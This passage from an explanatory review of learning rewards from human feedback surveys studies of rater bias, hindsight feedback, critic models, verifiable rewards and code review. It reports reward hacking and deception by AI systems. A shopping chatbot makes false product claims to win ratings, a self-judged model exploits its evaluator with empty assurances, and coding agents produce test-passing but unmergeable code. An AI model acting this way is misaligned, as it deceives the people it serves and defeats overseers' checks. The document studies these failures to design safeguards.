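*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested whether people can learn to choose as a given formula assumes. All the raters first learned the delivery game and its rewards. Some then saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others practised choosing by one of these measures on sample pairs, with feedback, before judging 50 pairs on their own. Another group had no extra training but answered a question about "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "better decision-making" (for regret) instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

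The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule. The last column compares how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour, which the researchers judged from graphs.

| Change | Intended rule | Raters (changed / control) | Matching choices, control | Matching choices, changed | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
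| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
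| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing raters the figures had a large effect, but it is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already have the reward and wouldn't need raters. Training raters is more practical, and it also worked well for partial return, even when they had to apply the rule to a game with different rewards. Part of training's effect may come from the wording of the question, since trained raters were also asked something more specific, such as which path had the highest score so far.

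Rewording the question alone did less. It moved choices towards partial return by about ten points and had no clear effect for regret, which raters already followed about 70% of the time. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, neither of two new questions significantly increased agreement with the rule it was written for. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make raters consider both the rewards in the clip and the van's prospects at the end. But by one measure, it brought their choices closer to regret than the question written for regret did.

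Raters who follow the rule more closely don't always produce a better reward. After raters were trained in partial return, their choices matched the rule much more often, but the learned reward got worse. The researchers attributed this to having too few clips that ended early at the destination. When they added 50 pairs with such clips and computed answers, the learned rewards improved.

The paper's explanation for why regret training didn't carry over to the new game is fatigue. Raters trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, but their average difficulty was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A simpler explanation is that the control group's preferences already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room to improve.

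Except for the on-screen results, the findings are uncertain because the groups were small. The statistical tests treated hundreds of comparisons from nine or ten people as independent, so one or two unusual raters could have affected the results more than the tests allow for. The researchers also discarded data from 19 of the 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment, mostly because they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention.

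These experiments didn't test whether raters favor appearance, because the van was an icon on a grid and no clip could look more graceful than another. The researchers also excluded anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep, the worst outcome in the game, over a clip in which it didn't. This is a sensible attention check, but in a study of appearance it could remove exactly the raters who notice a failure and prefer the clip anyway.

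### What raters think the agent can do

A rater who judges where behaviour is heading also has to guess how well the agent will behave later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater assumes perfect driving and rewards that road, an agent that makes mistakes may learn to take it and fall off the cliff.

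The researchers simulated this on a small grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a synthetic rater assumed a certain rate of random moves when comparing routes. When half of the agent's moves were random, its average return was −7.36 with a rater that assumed the right rate and −8.45 with one that assumed no random moves. An agent that made no random moves averaged 7.92 with a rater that assumed none, but only 3.47 with one that assumed half were random. But when the agent's error rate was 10%, a rater that assumed no errors produced a better agent than one that assumed the true rate.

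They then tested whether people's beliefs affect their choices. One group first watched a simulated car overtake safely and obey traffic laws, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of videos of the car, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After attention checks, the researchers analysed 46 people per group, counting only answers given with extreme confidence.

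People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means everyone in one group was more cautious than everyone in the other. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. People who had seen the crashes also described the car's abilities less favourably, which suggests the video changed their beliefs. It may also have reminded them of danger, and the study can't separate the two effects.

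Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations and regularly showing them its latest behaviour. They did not test how this advice affects a trained agent or whether it reduces raters' liking for appearance. Raters' beliefs about what an agent can learn could easily be mistaken for such a liking. A rater might choose the striding robot because they think it is easier to steer a steady walk towards the flag than to make a lurch reliable. The volunteer who preferred a two-legged attempt to a successful one-legged jump may have reasoned in this way. Raters who do so should change their choice if told that the stride never improves, whereas raters who simply enjoy the stride would have no reason to.

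### Separate questions and reasons

An overall choice combines success, efficiency and style, but a developer can ask raters about each separately, as on the BASALT form. For the flag clips, raters would then say that the lurching robot succeeded and the striding robot moved better, without having to decide which matters more.

It is best to ask raters about efficiency only when both robots succeed, because efficiency means little if a robot never reaches its goal. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' answers to one question can influence their answers to another, so a graceful stride could lead raters to judge a near miss a success.

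Raters can also give reasons for an overall choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Their reward model learned from 350 comparisons between drives over the same ground. For each preferred drive, the rater also ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

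The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons. Its parameters minimised

$$L = L_{\text{choice}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reasons}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{penalty}}$$

where $L_{\text{choice}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $L_{\text{reasons}}$ measures errors in predicting the ticked reasons, and $L_{\text{penalty}}$ discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. The robot then trained on the task reward plus the learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 on the learned part. Three people later compared the resulting drives without knowing which version had produced them.

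| Reward model trained with | Reached the goal (weight 0.1) | Preferred (weight 0.1) | Reached the goal (weight 0.2) | Preferred (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices helped, but the penalty alone did better than reasons on every measure in the table and required no extra work from raters. Combining reasons with the penalty raised success at the lower weight and reduced it at the higher one. This is weak support for collecting reasons, especially since most differences in success are only a few percentage points.

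At the higher weight, adding reasons to choices raised the share of comparisons the robot won from 23.1% to 66.6%, while its success rate rose by only 3.3 points. The robot also kept further from obstacles, so the judges may have been rewarding safer driving, and they may also have liked smoother paths. Nayak and colleagues did not ask a separate question about success, so their study measured style and competence but did not test whether reasons prevent one from being used as a proxy for the other.

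The method isn't designed to stop that. If a rater ticks "smoothness" as the reason for preferring the robot that strides past the flag, the choice still raises the reward for the stride, and the reason only helps the model link the preference to smoothness. Reasons would be a better safeguard if the developer used them to find and review comparisons in which a failure had won on smoothness alone. This relies on raters knowing and admitting why they chose, and few would tick a box saying they had preferred a failure because it looked better.

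### Waiting for the outcome

Another approach is to let raters see the outcome before they give feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, whose customers can't see the products' features. In the usual method, the customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. With hindsight feedback, the customer first decides whether to buy, finds out whether the product meets their needs and then rates the chatbot.

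A rating given at the end of the conversation depends on what the customer expects to get from their choice. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the customer more optimistic, without improving what the customer actually gets. This expected value resembles the apparent return in Lang and colleagues' theory, except that here the rater is mistaken about the future.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. Buying a suitable television at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If a false claim makes the customer 90% sure that one of the televisions has 8K, buying it appears to be worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An honest answer leads to no purchase, so a customer who rates the answers immediately will rate the false claim higher. A customer who rates them after discovering that the television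 lacks 8K will rate the honest answer higher, because the purchase turned out to be worth −1.

Real purchases would take too long and could harm people, so the researchers used a language model to play the customer, simulate the outcome and compare conversations. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but it must not depend on the chatbot's claims, or the chatbot could improve its rating by exaggerating.

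They then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
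| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned how their purchases turned out, they were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, though one led to much worse purchases. Once they learned the outcome, their satisfaction with that chatbot fell by more than a point. Much of their earlier approval must therefore have depended on a false belief about the product, since people who only enjoyed the chatbot's manner would have had no reason to lower their rating.

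This is the closest any of these interventions has come to testing pleasing impressions against results, and hindsight clearly helped. But the experiment addressed missing information rather than taste, since every customer had a stated requirement and cared whether the product met it. People took part only after training, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would learn from real customers' hindsight.

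For a robot, the equivalent can be simply to let the clip run until the robot reaches the flag or clearly misses it. The longer clip takes more time to watch, and the developer has to wait for an outcome that may come much later than the behaviour that caused it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

### Help from a critic model

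Sometimes raters are shown a failure but have trouble finding it, as with a subtle bug in a program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write comments on problems in code. To create test cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes.

CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, judges preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT dates from 2024, so current models would probably find more.

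CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. The researchers could make it write longer critiques, which caught more real problems but also included more false ones. Contractors wrote much more thorough reviews when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. They often deleted comments, and their edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the reviews they wrote alone.

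The critic also found problems in ratings that OpenAI had already collected for training ChatGPT. The researchers ran it on answers that a contractor had called "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

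The gap between 6% and 24% overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement. The 24% comes only from answers the critic had flagged, which were already more likely to be faulty. Some reviewers may also have accepted convincing but false complaints. Even so, the critic seems useful for deciding which answers need a second look.

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted ratings, because separate rounds of data collection and training would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which training might then reinforce.

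Their experiments tested whether people miss errors, not whether they forgive errors when the work is well presented. A subtle inserted bug barely changes how a program looks, so the reviewer has no reason to prefer the broken version. In the flag example, a critic could point out that the striding robot misses, but a rater who had already noticed the miss and liked the stride anyway would learn nothing new.

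CriticGPT was trained on people's ratings of its critiques, so it too could learn to impress its raters. The inserted bugs helped limit this by giving contractors a known error to look for in each critique. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good when they had no known bug to check against.

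## Objective checks and separate rewards for task and appearance

A critic can point out a failure, but the rater still decides how much it counts. If a program can measure success, a developer can take that decision away from the rater. A simulator can record whether a robot reached the flag, and a set of tests can check whether code gives the right outputs. Raters then only have to judge what these checks leave out, such as how well the robot walked.

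### Adding a reward for the task

The simplest arrangement adds a task reward to the reward learned from raters:

$$r = r_{\text{pref}} + w\,r_{\text{task}}$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the reward model's total for an attempt, $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the check records a success and 0 if it doesn't, and the developer chooses the weight $w$.

In the earlier two-clip calculation, the learned reward was 1 for the awkward success and 1.5 for the natural failure. Adding the task reward with weight $w$ raises the success to $1 + w$ and leaves the failure at 1.5, so the success scores higher when $w$ is above 0.5. If the agent starts by doing each equally often and trains with a KL penalty of 0.1, it reaches the flag in 27% of attempts when $w$ is 0.4, 73% when it is 0.6 and 99.3% when it is 1.

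A task weight that works for these two clips can fail later, because the agent keeps searching for behaviour with a higher learned reward. If it finds a failure that the reward model scores at 3, the awkward success still totals only 2 with a weight of 1. Reward models for robots also usually score every step, so an agent could get more reward by striding around forever than by finishing. Limiting the total preference reward for each attempt prevents both problems. If that total must lie between 0 and 1, any task weight above 1 ranks every success above every failure.

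Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) suggest in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* that a known task reward could be added to a preference reward for robots, but they didn't test this. In the study of reason labels, the off-road robot was trained on the sum of a task reward and a preference reward.

### Setting a minimum success rate

The developer can also choose how often the agent must succeed, then maximise the preference reward only among policies that meet this requirement:

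$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{\text{pref}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge c$$

$J_{\text{pref}}(\pi)$ is the average preference reward of policy $\pi$, and $c$ is the lowest acceptable success rate.

Requiring every attempt to succeed rules out the natural failure despite its lead of 0.5, and would do so even if the lead were 50. But no real robot succeeds every time, so the developer has to accept a lower rate, which gives the agent a reason to fail as often as allowed. With $c = 0.9$ and only these two behaviours available, the best policy reaches the flag in 90% of attempts and strides past it in the other 10%.

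A developer can enforce the requirement by adjusting the task weight during training, raising it when the agent's success rate is below the minimum and lowering it when the rate is above. With the same starting point and penalty as before, the weight settles at about 0.72. The result is still a weighted sum, but the developer chooses a minimum success rate, which is easier to reason about than a weight.

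Simply discarding all failed attempts works less well, because an agent that has never reached the flag would have nothing to learn from.

A minimum requirement suits goals where more isn't always better. For example, a reward for speed favoured the humanoid that rolled up the stairs over the one that walked. Both would probably have met a requirement to reach the top, and raters could then have chosen the one that walked.

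### Training on answers that a program can check

For tasks with clear right answers, developers can leave out the preference reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a language model's answer with a known one, or runs tests on its code, and rewards the model only for passing. Agents trained on game scores long before this. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) describes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards as widely used and cites DeepSeekMath (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) as examples.

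In their own experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The model had to put its final answer in a marked box, and a program gave a reward of 1 if the number matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. Some of this gain may have come from learning to use the box correctly, but a persuasive explanation could not have earned the reward for a wrong number.

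Models have also improved quickly on programming tasks with automatic tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The benchmark has 731 public tasks taken from real software projects. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training on checkable answers, because developers change many things between models.

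RLVR can't be used to train for a goal if nobody can write a check for it. That rules out much of what raters have judged in the studies so far, such as the elegance of a backflip or the beauty of a waterfall. It also rules out parts of ordinary technical work, since no simple test can show whether a program's documentation is clear. In other cases a check exists but is too expensive, as when an engineer would have to build and load a bridge to find out whether a design is sound.

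A check on the final answer can also reward the wrong skill, even when the check is accurate. Rentschler and Roberts gave a model each mathematics problem together with its true answer during training and rewarded it for a matching result, so it could earn the reward by copying. When they tested it with random answers from other problems, the model tended to argue for whatever answer it had received.

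Having a language model judge the reasoning gave a better result. It judged whether the whole solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even if that answer didn't match the correct one. A model trained on these judgements solved more than 80% of the problems despite the misleading answers. So a judged reward can sometimes teach a skill that a reward from an accurate check doesn't.

### A model that marks its own answers

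That judged reward is an example of what Rentschler and Roberts call reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation (RLME). The evaluator, which can be the model in training, reads a problem and a solution and answers a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that it gives to "Yes":

$$r = \ln p(\text{Yes})$$

This method had no access to the known answers, but at first it worked almost as well as RLVR on the school mathematics problems, and accuracy again passed 90%. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or including empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

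The researchers had the true answers, so they could measure this overoptimisation against actual quality. No human taste was involved. The evaluator was somewhat biased towards agreement, and training reinforced phrases that exploited this bias.

Using several evaluators didn't help much. Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model being trained found patterns that most of the evaluators accepted.

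Accuracy held up better when the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer to some of the problems before asking whether the solution was right. With known answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training, and with 1% it fell only slightly.

Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why a few known answers are enough. Suppose a model stops solving problems and writes persuasive nonsense, which raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on problems where the evaluator has no known answer. The reward on those problems rises by $\ln(0.99/0.90)$, or about 0.1. Where the evaluator does have the answer, the probability might drop from 0.99 to 0.0001, and the reward falls by about 9.2. If 1% of problems have known answers, the average loss is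 about 0.09 and roughly cancels the gain. At 10%, the loss is about ten times the gain. The model can't avoid the loss by solving only the problems with known answers, because it isn't shown which ones they are.

These probabilities are invented, and the experiment used a small model on problems with a single numerical answer. Still, the experiment suggests a safeguard for other tasks where checking every clip or program is too expensive. A developer could check a random sample and heavily penalize failures that looked like successes.

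The researchers also trained a model to answer questions about short texts using the sum of two rewards, a checked one for matching the known answer and a judged one for giving an answer that the text supported. They rescaled both to the same average and spread in each batch so that neither would dominate. Compared with training on the checked reward alone, the sum lowered average accuracy on the training datasets' held-out questions from 62.1% to 57.0%, with nearly two thirds of the drop coming from one of the eight datasets. On a separate benchmark that tests whether a model follows a text even when it contradicts common knowledge, the sum raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4%. The exact-match score didn't measure faithfulness to the text, so whether the trade was good depends on how much the developer values it.

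### Whether AI judges avoid the bias

An AI judge doesn't get tired or bored, but it may still favour certain looks, as the AI judges that chose heavily formatted responses did. For movement, the most direct evidence comes from Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, who trained a simulated humanoid to walk on a sum of four rewards:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{VLM}} + r_{\text{phys}} + r_{\text{GMP}}$$

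The first reward is for walking at a set speed and staying upright. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is a vision-language model's score for how good the gait looks. The third penalises abrupt or wasteful movement, using simulator measurements, and the last rewards resemblance to recorded human motion.

Fu and colleagues tested whether aesthetic scores could stand in for a measure of smoothness. They used four vision-language models to score about 100 clips each and compared the scores with joint acceleration, which measures how abruptly the joints change speed. All four models tended to score jerkier clips higher, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.82 and a mean of 0.66. When the researchers trained a humanoid with the aesthetic reward but without the physical correction, joint acceleration rose by 136%. They suggest that the models associate large, energetic movements with confident walking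 and small, smooth ones with stiffness.

During training, the models received only 12 frames per clip, covering 0.4 seconds. Still frames can show a robot's posture, but acceleration has to be inferred from small changes between them. Human raters have the same problem with torque, and replacing them with a model doesn't solve it.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clips came from two differently trained humanoids, one much jerkier than the other. If the judges preferred the jerkier one for another reason, such as its posture, the pooled clips would still show a positive correlation. On single clips, the four models' judgments agreed no better than chance.

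Another test in the paper does not fit the proposed bias well. The researchers trained humanoids to hold their torsos upright and swing their arms symmetrically, with nothing to discourage jerky legs. When these features were weighted most heavily, the humanoids' joint acceleration was almost five times that of the smoother PhySA humanoid, but their average aesthetic score was about the same (5.0 against 4.9 out of 10). If the judges strongly favoured jerkiness, the jerky humanoids should have scored much higher. The test does show that a good aesthetic score is not evidence of smooth movement.

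The 136% increase is also hard to interpret. The program obtained a new aesthetic score only once every 200,000 steps and added the same amount to the reward at every step in between. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a score of 6 added 0.05 per step, whatever the robot was doing. Such a reward can make staying upright more valuable, but it can't favour a jerky movement over a smooth one. With all four rewards in place, changing $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.8 made no measurable difference across 30 pairs of runs.

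Rewarding appearance and smoothness separately is a sensible design, but there is little evidence that it produces better walkers. The full method lowered joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method, but this came from one training run. In a repeat with three random seeds, the reduction was 7.2% and not statistically significant. Compared with three other methods, it lowered joint acceleration by 26 to 32%, but the humanoid also fell sooner, with episodes 37 to 60% shorter. The improvement didn't carry over to another simulator or to a model of a commercial robot.

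This may be partly because the weights depend on the simulator. Changing only the physics time step made the measured joint acceleration almost five times as large. A weight that balances task, appearance and smoothness in one simulator can therefore be far too high or too low in another, even if the developer wants the same behaviour.

No people scored these clips, so the study can't show whether human raters would have made the same choices. In the navigation study, smooth movement seemed human to the judges who reliably recognised people, so human and AI judges may well have different biases.

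### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

Whatever goes into a reward, a developer can test whether it ranks behaviour as a knowledgeable person would before spending days training on it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures this. A person first chooses the better clip in each of a set of pairs. A program then ranks the same pairs by their return under the reward and counts how often the two rankings match:

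$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which their preferences are opposite. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

If there are ten pairs with no ties and the reward ranks eight the same way as the person, the coefficient is $(8 - 2)/10 = 0.6$. If the reward instead ties the clips in two pairs that the person ranked, and ranks seven of the other eight pairs the same way as the person, it is $6/\sqrt{10 \times 8}$, or about 0.67. Tying two clips therefore lowers the coefficient less than ranking them the wrong way round.

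*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) tested this measure with eleven practitioners, who had to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad between two flags. They saw 15 pairs of clips with an expert's choice from each pair, and after each change to the weights, they saw each clip's new return. Six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not.

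The difference was only just significant ($p = 0.042$), and the results were uneven. With five people, an average of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 mean that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The coefficient seems to have helped more people find a reward that worked, but one or two different participants could have changed the result considerably. The expert was one of the researchers, so the study doesn't show how the method performs when experts disagree.

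The best way to look for a preference for appearance is to calculate the coefficient separately for pairs in which one clip succeeds at the task and the other looks better. If only 10 of 100 pairs have this conflict, and a reward ranks all 10 incorrectly and the other 90 correctly, its overall coefficient is still 0.8, but its coefficient on the conflicting pairs is −1.

The expert's ranking also has to be sound. If the expert prefers the robot that strides past the flag, a reward that ranks the clips the same way gets a perfect coefficient. The audit only measures differences between a reward and a person, so a developer worried that raters favor appearance needs an expert who has seen the outcomes and ranks clips by the task.

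Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, which limits the influence of pairs that the model gets badly wrong. They prove that, in an idealised limit, random mistakes in the choices don't change the best reward. For paired comparisons, the proof requires that the correct choice be more likely than the wrong one for every pair. That condition fails when 62% of raters choose the natural failure.

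### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

Relying on checks has a drawback when they measure only part of the job. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this for software in its *Research Update* (2025). It had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who originally did the tasks had written tests for them, which the agent couldn't see.

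The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks to judge whether the project could accept it without substantial further work. It couldn't accept any of them, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One didn't implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time people had needed for a typical task.

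The sample was small, the reviewers didn't work on the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed some of these problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests.

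The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI-written code by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the rate at which maintainers would accept AI-written code was about 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which it passed the tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

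Some rejections were for poor style, and some were for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. Style is more than appearance here, because other people have to read and modify the code later. This is the clearest case so far of raters being right and the task score being too narrow. METR doesn't regard the result as a fixed limit on the models' ability, since each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer current.

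Tests can also misjudge code. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject code that works. Others check too little and accept incomplete code. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, at least a tenth of all the tasks are both broken and passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An agent trained on tests like these could learn to guess unstated details or leave work unfinished.

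Newer benchmarks try to combine checks with expert judgement. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing tests as well as criteria for style, scope and the quality of the model's own tests. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, designed the benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would accept the result. In June 2026, the best score on the hardest tasks was 13.4%, according to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), but stronger models have come out since. The tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so the gap between 13.4% and 80.3% doesn't measure how much the ordinary tests miss.

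But maintainers' approval isn't a reliable measure of success either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Reviewers can't see a program's speed by reading its code, just as they can't see torque in a video, and they can easily accept a clear explanation of why a change should help in place of a measurement.

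A similar disagreement appears in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), which looked at changes meant to tidy up code without altering what it does. Maintainers accepted 73.5% of them. Many of the accepted changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags errors and poor style, though they often removed old warnings too. It is less clear here whether the maintainers were wrong, because a warning can be trivial and they may have had good reason to ignore it.

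### When the check and the rater disagree

Suppose that a check records the lurching robot as a success and the striding robot as a failure, but raters prefer the stride. The raters may be wrong, or the check may be, for instance if a faulty sensor put the flag in the wrong place. What the agent learns depends on how the developer has combined the two:

| Reward | If the raters are wrong | If the check is wrong |
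|---|---|---|
| Preference only | The agent learns to miss the flag | The error has no effect |
| Weighted sum | A large enough task weight corrects the raters | The same weight overrules raters who were right |
| Minimum success rate | The agent misses only as often as the minimum allows | The agent loses good behaviour, though raters still choose among what passes |
| Check only | The agent learns to reach the flag | Nothing corrects the error |

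When a human comparison and an objective check disagree, none of these rewards can show which is wrong, so a person has to review some of the disagreements. A reviewer with a better view and a record of the outcome can decide which one to correct. If the same kind of disagreement keeps recurring, the cause is probably a poor camera angle, a preference the raters share or a gap in the check, rather than a careless rater.

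Some apparent disagreements between raters and the task reward are correct choices. In human comparisons of a simulated hopping robot, Rajaram and colleagues found that raters preferred some clips with a low task reward. A rater could have chosen such a clip correctly because the other one was even worse. The reviewer therefore needs to see both clips in a pair.

Looking only at disagreements between the rater and the check would miss cases where both are wrong. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 17 of the 28 accepted changes with tests had tests that also passed on the original, slower code. A maintainer could approve one of these changes, and every test could pass, even if the change made the program no faster.
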